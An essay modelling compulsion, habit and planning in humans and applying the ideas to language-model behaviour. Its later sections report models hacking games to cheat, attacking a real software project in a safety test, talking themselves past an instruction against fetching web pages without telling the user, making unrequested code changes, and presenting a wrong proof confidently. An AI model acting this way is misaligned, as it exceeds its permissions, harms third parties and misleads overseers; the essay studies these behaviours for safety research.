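The plan with the lowest expected loss is to check every ninth step if h is 0.001, every third step if h is 0.01, and every step once h rises above 0.04. A person who believes h is 0.05 when it is actually 0.001 checks nine times as often as needed, but every check is the right choice given that belief.

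Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024), in *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, identify a more specific fault. They simulated agents that planned optimally but held false beliefs about washing their hands before cooking. The agents that washed or checked compulsively differed clearly from the rest in one belief. On average, they underestimated the chance that washing works by 37 percentage points. The more agents underestimated it, the longer and more frequent their episodes were. Exaggerating the danger of dirty hands could also start an episode, but the episode lasted only one or two repetitions.

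### Do people with OCD trust the past too little?

Fradkin and colleagues tested 58 people from the general population, about 40% of whom scored above the clinical cutoff for OCD symptoms. On each trial, participants saw three arrows, one of which predicted where a target would appear, and at some point a different arrow became the useful one. People with more symptoms behaved as if what they had learned was more likely to be out of date. The correlation was 0.31 when the useful arrow was right 75% of the time, and a non-significant 0.24 when it was always right. They did not cling to the old arrow after the change, contrary to what a simple view of OCD as inflexibility would predict. However, the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for depression, so it may not be specific to OCD.

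Two patient studies from 2025 fit the idea. In *Clozapine-induced obsessive-compulsive symptoms in schizophrenia*, patients with OCD checked most when uncertainty was high, and in those conditions the patients who checked more also answered more accurately (a correlation of 0.61). Their checking gave them useful information, though healthy volunteers reached high accuracy with less checking. *The metacognitive paradox of OCD* compared 29 patients with 29 healthy people in a game whose hidden rule changed without warning. The patients were less confident overall, but their confidence depended more on the latest evidence, as one would expect if they gave little weight to what they had learned earlier.

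People with more compulsive symptoms may have trouble telling stable conditions from unstable ones, rather than simply being too uncertain everywhere. *Disrupted state transition learning as a computational marker of compulsivity* found that they changed their expectations too quickly when the rules of a task were stable and too slowly when the rules changed. Too much uncertainty fits the first result but not the second, because a person who always expects change should adjust quickly when it happens.

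Freeland, Suthaharan and colleagues (2026), in *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating*, also found a mixed pattern. They analysed data from 403 people who had played an online card game in which the best of three decks sometimes changed. Those with more OCD symptoms started out expecting more change, but they were slower to update their beliefs about which deck paid best. OCD symptoms were closely correlated with paranoia (0.63), and both go with frequent switching, so earlier studies that did not measure paranoia may have attributed some of its effects to OCD. The participants were not patients, and they played during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when obsessive-compulsive symptoms were unusually common.

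The fault could also lie in how people apply what they learn from small goals to larger ones. Geana, Boisseau and colleagues (2026), in *OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty from Local Goals to Global Goals*, had 20 patients and a healthy comparison group play a shooting game. Players aimed at targets sent out by a series of hidden cannons, whose positions gave clues to the position of a more valuable spaceship. Both groups learned where each cannon was, but only the healthy players used this to aim better at the start of each new round. The patients also stayed longer with cannons they had already located. Similarly, a person might establish that their hands are clean without becoming any surer that they are safe from illness. That would explain why one more successful check doesn't end the doubt, but the study was small and the patients' final guess about the spaceship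 was only slightly worse.

The 2025 review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* concludes that patients may well handle uncertainty badly, but that researchers still disagree about how well the findings replicate and which computation is impaired.

### Gradual growth, thresholds and longer thought

In the memory-trace model, a small imbalance has no effect, but a large enough one makes the habit of taking intrusive thoughts seriously build up over many episodes. The two-system model also needs a sufficiently uneven division of learning. The values inside each of its systems can grow very large, but they have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the combined values that control behaviour stay small. Neither model gives the ritual an ever-increasing value, unlike Redish's rule, which does so for a drug.

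Under the uncertainty account, behaviour can change while the value of the ritual stays the same. In the door example, a tenfold rise in h makes checking about three times as frequent, until the person checks at every step. Checking would escalate over time only if the doubt itself grew. There is some evidence that it can, as Rigoux and colleagues cite experiments in which healthy people who had to check excessively began to doubt themselves. Repetition may also keep a false belief from being corrected. In the simulations, compulsive agents went straight from washing to cooking only 26% of the time, so they rarely saw that a single wash was enough.

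The models also differ in how longer thinking would affect the agent. The agent in the memory-trace model doesn't plan. If it could use an accurate model of its world to predict the consequences of its actions, it would ignore the thought, because ignoring it is worth 0 and taking it seriously is worth −0.34. But thinking longer would not stop a ritual already under way, because in the obsession state the ritual really is the best option. In the two-system model, longer thinking would correct the agent's values only if the agent recalculated them from the actual costs. More calculation with the same distorted values would reproduce the error, although choosing the highest-valued action more consistently could still keep the agent out of the cycle.

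If the fault is excessive uncertainty, extra thought alone should not help. A person who believes that h is 0.05 will check at every step even if they calculate perfectly, but learning that h is really 0.001 would cut the checking to every ninth step. An AI assistant with this fault might keep re-checking its code however long it reasoned, but stop once it had a reliable record showing that nobody had changed the files. It would also produce conflicting results on two of the tests for compulsion. It would keep checking certified code because it doubted that the certificate still applied, but it would defend each check when asked, so its behaviour would match its own judgement.

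Szalisznyó and Silverstein (2021), in *Computational Predictions for OCD Pathophysiology and Treatment*, describe a study in which patients with OCD learned an accurate model of their environment but made less use of it when they acted. Because a better model helps only if it guides behaviour, correcting such patients' beliefs might leave much of their checking in place.

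## Planning, habit and what decides between them

A person can know that a door is locked and still go back to check it. Many neuroscientists explain such gaps between knowledge and action by saying that planning and habit both control behaviour. Planning takes computation, so giving an AI system more computing power might remove a quirk it has stored as a habit, but would not remove a quirk in the goals it plans for.

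### Two ways to choose an action

A classic version of the devaluation test shows the difference between planning and habit. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unappealing, for instance by pairing them with illness, and give the rat the lever again. This time no pellets arrive, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing leads to food it no longer wants. Rats that had moderate training press much less than before, while rats that had extensive training keep pressing despite no longer wanting the food.

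Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the two results with two kinds of reinforcement learning. In model-based control, or planning, the rat works out the consequences of pressing. Pressing brings a pellet that is now worth nothing, so pressing is worth nothing. In model-free control, the rat looks up a stored value for pressing. That value isn't tied to a particular food, so it stays high until the rat presses again and gets a pellet it no longer wants.

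Long practice doesn't always produce habits. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods still respond to devaluation after extensive training. Planning also seems to control the last step before the food, going to the tray, for longer than it controls the lever press, though fewer experiments have tested this. Damage to one part of the rat's brain prevents the shift to habit, while damage to another part makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation, so each system can apparently take over when the other fails.

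### The two-step task

Researchers often use a game called the two-step task to measure the balance between planning and habit in people. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a version with spaceships. The player chooses one of two ships. The first flies to planet A 70% of the time and to planet B 30% of the time, and the second does the reverse. On each planet the player picks one of two aliens, which may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

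Unusual flights help researchers tell the two strategies apart. Suppose a player takes the first ship, lands on planet B against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to take the first ship again, because that choice led to a win. A planner becomes more likely to switch, because the treasure was on planet B and the second ship goes there more often. Most people's choices look like a mixture of the two, and researchers estimate how much weight each person gives to planning.

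### Three rules for dividing control

When the two systems disagree, something has to settle which one guides the action. Researchers call this process arbitration.

Daw and colleagues propose that the system with the less uncertain estimate controls behavior. Planning makes better use of scarce experience, because one new fact immediately changes every estimate that depends on it. But planning also introduces errors, because no brain can explore every possible sequence of actions and outcomes, and these errors build up with each step of the search. Looking up a stored value adds almost no such error, so with enough practice the stored value of the lever press becomes the more certain estimate. Going to the tray takes one less step of search, so planning keeps its advantage there. Planning also keeps its advantage when the rat has to divide its experience between two actions and two foods.

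Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, suggest that the brain judges each system by its record. The habit system is unreliable if rewards keep surprising it, and the planning system is unreliable if actions keep leading somewhere unexpected. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, use a version of this rule. In simplified notation, with the same constants A and B in both directions, it is:

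f = A / [1 + e^(B(1 − u_habit))]

g = A / [1 + e^(B(1 − u_plan))]

P = f / (f + g)

Here u_habit and u_plan are the uncertainties of the two systems, from 0 to 1. The rate of switching from habit to planning is f, and the rate of switching back is g. P is planning's share of control once the balance settles.

Suppose A = 1, B = 4 and the habit system's uncertainty is 0.5. If the planning system's uncertainty is 0.3, f is 0.119, g is 0.057 and planning gets 68% of the control. If the planning system's uncertainty rises to 0.6, g rises to 0.168 and planning's share falls to 42%.

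That can be enough to change what an agent does, because the model averages the values from the two systems according to their shares. Suppose the checking assistant is working on certified code, where another check finds nothing and wastes time worth 0.02, so planning values it at −0.02. The habit system still holds a value of +0.03 from earlier jobs, in which a second check was worth 0.05 and took time worth 0.02. With 68% planning, the average is about −0.004 and the assistant is more likely to stop. With 42% planning and the same habit value, the average is about +0.009 and the assistant is more likely to check again.

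The third rule weighs the benefit of planning against the resources it uses. Kool and colleagues argue that people plan when the extra reward is worth the time and mental effort. In *The Curse of Planning*, people relied more on model-free learning when they had to do a demanding second task at the same time, which fits the idea that planning uses up a limited resource. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* measures the downside of deliberating as the reward an animal could have collected by acting quickly instead.

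Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested the third rule in 2017 by multiplying the prizes by five on some rounds. Suppose planning earns an extra 0.06 on an ordinary round, but the effort is as unwelcome as losing 0.10. Planning is then worthwhile only when the larger prize raises the gain to 0.30. In a redesigned two-step task where planning earned more than habit, people planned more when the stakes were high. In the original task, where planning brought no advantage, higher stakes didn't change how much people planned. The first two rules can't explain this pattern, because a bigger prize doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate.

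One objection to the third rule is that working out whether planning is worthwhile would itself take planning, and so on without end. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain avoids this by learning from experience how much reward each system brings, minus the effort it takes. *When models matter* (2026) supports the idea that people learn when to plan. Participants who practised a task whose starting point changed often, which made planning more useful, planned more in a later test.

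### Is weak planning behind compulsions?

If planning normally keeps outdated habits in check, people who plan less should be more prone to compulsions. Gillan and colleagues tested this online with the two-step task, first in 548 people and then in another 1,413, adjusting for age, gender and IQ. In the first group, each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms was associated with 14% less planning. The second group showed the same link for OCD, eating disorders, alcohol addiction and impulsivity, but not for depression or anxiety. When the researchers regrouped 209 questionnaire items by how people answered them, one dimension combined compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts. Each standard deviation increase on that dimension was associated with 17% less planning.

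The link between compulsivity and planning has held up, but it is small. Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, pooled five datasets with 4,990 people, including Gillan and colleagues' larger sample. The compulsive dimension accounted for only about 1% of the differences in planning. A person's score on the two-step task is therefore a very poor guide to whether they have compulsions.

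To find the cause of the imbalance, Kim and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 patients with OCD and 30 healthy people as they played a coin-collecting game. In some rounds only coins of one colour counted, which favoured planning. In others every coin counted, so habit was good enough. Overall, the patients relied more on habit than the healthy group did. In the fitted model, the patients' planning system was more uncertain than the healthy group's, while their habit system was about equally uncertain. Greater uncertainty in planning also made the assistant check again in the worked example. The result fits the theory that people with OCD doubt their knowledge of how one situation leads to another, since such doubts would make any plan look unreliable.

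The scans pointed to a region of the prefrontal cortex that seems to track how reliable each system is. In the patients, this region responded less to the reliability of planning and was less strongly coupled to the putamen, which is involved in habits. Patients with weaker coupling had more severe compulsions (r = −0.57). However, 27 of the 30 patients were taking serotonin-enhancing drugs, so some of the differences from the healthy group may reflect medication. Kim and colleagues adjusted the correlation for drug doses, but a correlation in 30 people can't show that weak coupling causes compulsions.

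The fault may lie in choosing between the systems rather than in either system alone. In *Impairment of arbitration between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* (2023), Ruan, Seger and colleagues gave a similar game to 30 other patients and 120 healthy volunteers. The patients relied more on habit when planning was the better strategy, and kept switching between the two when habit was better. Healthy volunteers with many obsessive-compulsive symptoms also switched more than those with few.

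Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Disorders of compulsivity*, added 19 patients with alcohol use disorder to the same OCD data. When planning was the better strategy, it best explained 51% of these patients' choices, compared with 58% in a matched healthy group. When habit was better, planning best explained 45% of their choices, compared with 34% in the healthy group. These patients planned too little when planning was better and too much when habit was better, so a general preference for habit can't explain their results.

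### Problems with the habit explanation

If compulsions are habits that have grown too strong, researchers should be able to create weaker versions in healthy people through practice. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to do this. In one, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it was safe. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

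Only one earlier study had shown that long training makes people insensitive to devaluation, and two of the five attempts were direct efforts to repeat it. De Wit and colleagues conclude that when compulsive people fail devaluation tests, weak planning is a more likely reason than overactive habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, had no more success with a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it.

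*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on people's own phones and found that longer training produced habits. But in an exploratory analysis, people who showed more model-free learning in the two-step task were more goal-directed in the devaluation test, not more habitual. If that result holds up, the two tests measure different things. Habits might not depend on stored values at all. In the model from *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, the agent counts how often it has taken each action in a given context, and a higher count makes it more likely to repeat that action.

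The two-step task is also an imperfect test of habit. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people who got more detailed instructions mostly planned, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, which discusses the same research, suggests that some apparent habits are plans based on a misunderstanding of the game. For example, a player who believes that a lucky spaceship brings treasure wherever it lands would choose it again after every win, which would look like habit.

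A low planning score could also be a sensible response to the original game, because planning barely increases winnings there. Kool and colleagues found no significant correlation between planning and winnings among 197 players (r = 0.10), but a correlation of 0.55 among 184 players of their redesigned version. Some low scorers with compulsive symptoms may therefore be poor at planning, while others may have misunderstood the rules or decided that planning wasn't worth the effort. Adjusting for IQ would only partly separate these explanations.

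### Quirks in habits and quirks in goals

Extra computing power would have a different effect under each of the three arbitration rules. Under the cost rule, the system would plan more because planning would take less effort. Under Daw and colleagues' rule, a more thorough search contains fewer errors, so the system would choose planning over habit more often. Under the reliability rule, extra computing power would lead to more planning only if it made the planning system's predictions more accurate. If the system was wrong about what its actions lead to, its predictions would stay inaccurate however long it searched, until it got better information.

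Where planning gains control, it should weaken quirks stored as habits. In the worked example, the assistant stops checking certified code once planning has more than 60% of the control, because the −0.02 from planning then outweighs the +0.03 from habit when each is weighted by its share of control.

A quirk in the goals is different, because more planning can make the assistant act on it more often. Suppose the assistant has no habit of checking, but its goals include the bonus of ε = 0.01 for each check. It leaves certified code alone, because the penalty for a check is larger than the bonus. With enough computing power to look for better plans, it might discover that re-running a single tiny test also counts as a check and carries a penalty of only 0.005. Each check then adds a net 0.005, so the assistant repeats the tiny test until it runs out of steps. The bonus is the same size as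 before, and the quirk was mild only because the assistant hadn't yet found a check with a penalty smaller than the bonus.

Hogarth's account of addiction has the same structure. Better planning might help a drinker foresee the next morning's regret, but only if avoiding that regret is one of their goals.

Real systems often combine planning and habit within a single decision. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum* proposes that people plan a few steps ahead and rely on stored values for everything beyond that point. Planning further ahead reduces the effect of an error in those values, because the error is discounted over more steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.03 that lies ten steps ahead changes the value of the present choice by about 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error changes that value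 by about 0.027. Deeper planning may therefore do little to reduce the effect of a stored quirk in a system that weights distant rewards heavily.

Quirks can also move between planning and habit. Kool and colleagues describe a method called Dyna, in which an agent uses its model of the world to simulate experiences and trains its habits on them. This corrects outdated habits without new real experience if the goals are sound. But if the goals include a bonus for checking, the simulations can also make checking a habit, which might remain after someone fixed the goals. Habits can influence planning too, since they sometimes determine which goals a person pursues.

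### Why language models don't divide so neatly

A language model has no separate planner for an arbitration rule to switch on. The same weights produce both its quick answers and its long chains of reasoning. But a network can learn to plan without a built-in planner. Guez and colleagues showed this in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) by training a network on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, purely by trial and error, without giving it a planning algorithm or a model of the game. The trained network solved more puzzles when it had extra steps of computation before its first move, as one would expect from a planner.

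*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, wrote rhyming couplets. The model often had possible rhyme words active in its internal state before it began the second line. When the researchers changed those words, the model wrote the line differently. An answer without written reasoning can therefore still involve some planning, so researchers can't assume it is pure habit.

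There are also methods of choosing that lie between habit and planning. One is the successor representation, which appeared earlier in models of addiction and OCD. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, explain what it can and can't do. The agent stores M, the number of times it expects to reach each later situation, with distant visits counting for less. It stores the reward R for each situation separately, and multiplies the two when it has to choose:

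V(now) = sum over all later situations s of M(now, s) × R(s)

The agent adjusts at once if a reward changes, as a planner would. But a change in the route to the reward leaves M out of date, and the agent goes wrong, as one acting from habit would. In Russek and colleagues' maze example, the agent can head straight for a newly placed reward but can't work out a detour when a barrier blocks its usual path.

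This matters for testing the checking assistant. Suppose it has stored a prediction that a first check finds a mistake 10% of the time, and that finding one is worth 1. The check is then worth 0.1, well above the 0.02 the assistant loses by checking. If the user says that mistakes don't matter in this draft, the reward for finding one falls to 0 and the assistant stops checking. If a verifier certifies the code instead, finding a mistake would still be worth 1, but checks no longer find any. The assistant still relies on the stored 10%, which is now wrong, so it keeps checking. An evaluator would conclude that the assistant plans after running only the first test, but might blame a habit after running only the second. Russek and colleagues also describe versions that update M by replaying past experience or by recalculating at the moment of choice, which can handle more kinds of change.

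Written reasoning lets a language model work through consequences at greater length, but the same weights that contain the quirk also produce each step of the reasoning. They influence which options the model considers and when it stops. The final answer also may not follow from the reasoning. In answer thrashing, for example, a model keeps returning to an answer it has rejected in its reasoning.

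Evaluators could still look for the difference in behaviour by giving a model the same certified code with several limits on its reasoning, while keeping the number of available checks and the resources each one uses the same. If unnecessary checks become rarer as the limit rises, the quirk behaves like a habit that planning can override. If the model uses the extra reasoning to find checks that use fewer resources or new excuses for checking, the quirk behaves like part of its goals. If nothing changes until the model learns how the certificate works, the quirk more likely comes from a false belief about what its checks can achieve.

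## Signs of compulsion in current language models

Reports published in 2026 revealed several behaviours that might meet at least one of the four tests for a compulsion. Most of these behaviours appear in system cards, the documents in which a company reports its tests of a new model.

### Working out 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the closest match, which the company calls "answer thrashing". In one training episode, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It correctly reduced the problem to −½S = −12, which makes S 24, but wrote that S was 48. It noticed the mistake, worked out 24 again, and wrote 48 again. Its reasoning included many remarks such as "I keep writing 48 by accident" and "I think a demon has possessed me". Its final answer derived 24 in one line and gave 48 in the next.

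The answer key for this problem was wrong, so training had rewarded the model more for 48 than for 24. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with this fault. The researchers traced the 48 using an attribution graph, which follows an output back through the model's internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can interpret). They found a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which translates internal activity into words, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" for part of the problem statement.

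This resembles a habit, because a familiar cue triggered the response before the model had calculated anything. The model then repeatedly got the calculation right, but this didn't change what it wrote.

A long loop of this kind doesn't require a growing urge. Suppose the memorised link makes the model write 48 nine times out of ten when it states the answer. On average, it will write 48 nine times before its first 24, even though the link never gets stronger. Each 48 already on the page might also make the next one more likely, which would lengthen the loop without changing the model's weights.

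Anthropic later saw the same behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. It estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, and that it was about 70% less common in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. Thrashing also has causes other than wrong answer keys. In an example that *Answer Thrashing* takes from the system card, the model tried to write the variable name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault", and commented "I literally cannot help myself". Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing.

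Of the four tests, thrashing most clearly meets the one about acting against one's own judgement. The devaluation test is harder to apply because the faulty answer key still rewarded 48 in the triangle problem. Researchers could run this test by telling the model that the key had been corrected and seeing what it wrote before any further training. The variable names are better evidence of persistence without reward, since a wrong name would probably break the code.

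Thrashing rarely stops a model from doing its task. Mythos Preview usually recovered, but it occasionally gave up and submitted something empty, such as a blank list. Anthropic saw no distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to arise often outside training.

It's also doubtful that thrashing involves a value. The checking assistant gives up time to get its bonus, but nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 would have given up anything to write 48. Its behaviour may be more like a repeated slip of the tongue than a preference that has grown.

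### How much of it imitates human text?

Opus 4.6 also wrote that its fingers were possessed. It has no fingers, so it must have picked up that way of describing a mistake from people. The researchers traced the wrong answer itself, however, to a memorised response to this problem, and a model could make the same error without any dramatic commentary.

Internal measurements don't settle how to interpret the commentary. In Opus 4.6, a feature linked to panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. It was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, far more than the share with thrashing. In an average of 40 Mythos Preview episodes, activity linked to stubbornness and outrage jumped at the first wrong answer, stayed high during the loop, and returned to normal when the model recovered. However, Anthropic's *System Card*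 (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 warns that such measurements also respond to the surface meaning of the text. Angry words alone could therefore raise the reading for outrage.

When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6, the model named thrashing as an unusually plausible source of bad experience. One copy described it as "a conflict between what you compute and what you're compelled to do". That is a fair description of the fourth test, but it is weak evidence about the model's inner life, partly because some of the interviewed copies had read drafts of the system card.

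### Needless checks and endless reversals

Early users of Claude Opus 5 reported behaviour much closer to the checking example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, employees saw it reconsider its answers in loops and recheck answers it had already verified, especially at higher effort settings, which let it reason more. Outside users noticed that the model sometimes performed worse at higher effort.

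These informal reports gave no counts, and Anthropic notes that some of the pilot feedback didn't match its own measurements. The reports also fit several explanations. A higher effort setting may simply reduce the effective penalty for each check. The model might also give too little weight to its earlier checks, as some researchers think people with OCD do. A devaluation test would need a trusted outside certificate, and the model's own earlier verification can't replace it.

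Anthropic has measured a related behaviour, in which a model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. It sampled transcripts at regular intervals during the later stages of training and had a language model judge them. The share of transcripts with this many reversals never exceeded 4% for Opus 5, whereas it had exceeded 10% early on for Opus 4.8.

In one episode, Opus 5 changed its mind 30 times on a probability problem for which it had found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. Its uncertainty was reasonable, but the reversals weren't useful. If both answers are equally likely to be the expected one, and further thought can't show which is, the model gains nothing by switching and should pick one immediately.

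Opus 4.8 came closer to a compulsion when it had to decide which local network names a piece of code should accept. Several times it wrote "FINAL. No more changes" or something similar, then reopened the question. It was breaking its own resolutions to stop, which it would not have needed to make if it still thought the question was open.

This behaviour shrank with further training, unlike the learned value of a drug in Redish's model of addiction. Both the reversals and the outbursts of frustration became rarer by the end of Opus 4.8's training. Anthropic had not penalised the model for expressing either in its reasoning, so it believes that the uncertainty and frustration really did decrease. One plausible reason is that endless reversals use up steps and seldom improve an answer, so the ordinary reward for good answers discourages them.

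Less indecision doesn't always come with less expressed distress, though. Opus 5 was less prone to long reversals than Opus 4.8 but expressed strong distress more often, at a rate that peaked at 0.2% of sampled transcripts. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports slightly less frequent distress than in other recent models.

### Trying a broken tool 847 times

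Mythos Preview once had to answer a simple question using a command-line tool that returned no output. It made 847 attempts, trying increasingly unusual workarounds and leaving comments such as "This is getting desperate" in its code. Towards the end, it repeatedly redrafted an apology for not having an answer.

A rough calculation shows when an agent should give up. Suppose the model initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the tool is permanently broken, and that a working tool would respond to one attempt in ten. Suppose also that the answer is worth 1 and each attempt carries a penalty of 0.02, the same as a check in the checking example. After 14 failures, another attempt has less than a 2% chance of success and is no longer worth making. No realistic penalty could justify 847 attempts of the same kind. But Mythos Preview kept changing its approach, and each new workaround had its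 own chance of success. The model may have been too optimistic about those chances or given too little weight to wasted effort, but neither fault is a compulsion.

In another episode, the model was asked to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved. It announced that it was giving up but kept trying. It then settled on a trivial special case, with some of the variables set to zero, and went over this approach 56 times before confidently presenting an incorrect proof. As in the "FINAL" episode, its behaviour didn't match its words. However, it was still trying to produce the proof it had been asked for, and Anthropic doesn't report whether a penalty for each attempt would have stopped it.

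Simple repetition may be becoming less common. In Opus 5's training, Anthropic found very few cases of the model retrying the same failed action many times.

### Does cheating depend on the price of the alternative?

Gerson and Aditya ran one of the few experiments that varied a price directly, in a short project for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Their agents played tic-tac-toe against a program that played perfectly, on a six-by-six board where four in a row wins. An agent gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. Each agent first played a practice game it was bound to lose, so that it would learn how strong the opponent was. In the official game, the agent could buy a hint showing the best next move, or cheat by hacking the game.

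The researchers varied how many points were deducted for using a hint and ran 20 games at each level. As the deduction rose, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro used fewer hints and cheated more, roughly linearly. When the deduction was 11 points, they almost never used a hint, because a win would then leave them with 10 − 11 = −1 point, the same as a loss. The pattern also appeared in chess.

This looks much more like calculation than compulsion. The results also give a rough measure of how reluctant each model was to cheat. Suppose that one hint is enough to win and that cheating always works. If a hint uses up 4 of 10 points, an honest win leaves 6 points and a dishonest one leaves 10. A model that cheats half the time is then acting as if cheating also took away 4 points. By this measure, GPT-5 was the most reluctant, followed by o3 and then Gemini 3 Pro.

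Three less capable models, o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS, weren't sensitive to price in this way. They often bought the hint even when doing so left them no better off than losing. Gerson and Aditya take this as a sign that these models weren't deciding rationally. But a model that cared about winning for its own sake, or strongly disliked cheating, might make the same choice.

The experiment also made the honest alternative less attractive without adding any deterrent to cheating. A person with a severe drinking problem might also drink more when other pleasures became more expensive. A stricter test would subtract points for each attempt to cheat and check whether cheating fell as the penalty rose.

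Early in some games, o3 tried to read the opponent's code and failed. Gerson and Aditya replayed four games from just before and just after each of o3's actions, 20 times each. The failed attempt revealed nothing useful about the opponent, yet it made o3 more likely to cheat later, which doesn't fit pure calculation. o3 may have continued in the direction set by its earlier action, much as repeating an action can make it more likely in some models of habit. GPT-5 showed no such effect, and replays of four games are only moderate evidence.

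### Acting against its own judgement

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes how Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports the institute's later replays of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

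The model therefore acted against its stated judgement, with more serious consequences than an unnecessary check. But an agent can recognise that an action is harmful and still give the harm too little weight against finishing its task, which would be dangerous but not necessarily compulsive. The model may also have doubted what it was told about the target. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said they were being tested, which makes their improvement harder to interpret.

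Sometimes a model changes its judgement just before it acts. In one case, Opus 5 had instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line tools. In its reasoning, it first called the instructions "unambiguous", then argued that this reading would make the rule absurd, and concluded that using such a tool was acceptable. It went ahead without telling the user, and by then its stated judgement agreed with its behaviour. This resembles the account of addiction in which a cue temporarily changes what a person believes.

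Opus 5 also had a milder habit that comes close to the definition of a value quirk. During training it often added unrequested fixes, tests and files. In one episode, the user wanted only an explanation of some code. The model noted this in its reasoning ("explanation, not changes") and considered asking for permission, but fixed a bug anyway. It told the user what it had done and offered to undo it. The episode earned no reward. Anthropic's description doesn't show whether the model would have left the bug alone if the fix had had serious downsides, so this could be an ordinary preference for tidy code.

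A model's output can also differ from its reasoning without any sign of a struggle. When Opus 5 estimated how likely some code was to compile, its reasoning settled on 0.85 several times, but it submitted 0.82 without explanation. Most such discrepancies involved estimates or readings from figures. A gap between reasoning and output is therefore weak evidence of compulsion unless the behaviour also keeps recurring and the model tries to stop and fails.

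### Which tests remain

The table sets out the evidence on each test. "Not reported" means that the accounts of these episodes don't include the relevant test.

| Behaviour | Continues when it no longer pays? | Ignores its own cost? | Crowds out the task? | Contradicts stated judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer thrashing | Unclear, because the answer key sometimes still rewarded it | Not reported | Occasionally | Yes |
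| Re-verifying answers | Unclear without an outside certificate | Not reported | Possibly, at high effort | Not reported |
| Repeated reversals | Probably, in some episodes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, in some episodes |
| Retrying a broken tool | Probably | Not reported | Unclear | Not reported |
| Cheating at games | Not reported | Not reported, but it depends on the price of a hint | Not reported | Not reported |
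| Attacking in the UK test | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Often |

None of these behaviours meets all four tests. Answer thrashing comes closest, and the main uncertainty is whether the model would keep writing a memorised answer after learning that the answer no longer earned any reward. There is least evidence on devaluation and cost, the two tests that best separate a compulsion from a strong preference.

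Researchers could run both tests on needless checking without access to a model's weights, by adapting the points system from the tic-tac-toe experiment. A coding agent would earn 10 points for correct work, receive a certificate from a verifier that had proved reliable in practice rounds, and lose a set number of points for each further check. If the agent kept checking certified code when there was no penalty but stopped when the penalty was 1 point, it would have a weak preference for checking. If it still checked when the penalty was 5 points, but avoided other actions with the same penalty and advised against the check when asked, the case for a compulsion would be much stronger than any current one.

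## How training turns a small reward error into a frequent behaviour

When developers train a language model on a proxy score, they usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. The strength of this penalty, β, largely determines whether a small mistake in the score changes behaviour slightly or dominates it.

### Why a small bonus can have a large effect

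Suppose the checking assistant has finished a piece of work and can either hand it in or make one needless check first. Before training, it makes the check 1% of the time. A faulty scorer then gives work with the extra check ε more than the same work without it, even after subtracting the cost of the check. If p is the new probability of checking and p₀ the old one, training tries to maximize:

εp − β × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

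The first term is the average bonus. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence, which is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as the two move apart. At the maximum, a tiny change in p makes no difference to the total, which gives:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + ε/β

Since p/(1 − p) is the odds of checking, the best policy multiplies the old odds by exp(ε/β). A 1% habit has odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 0.1, the results are:

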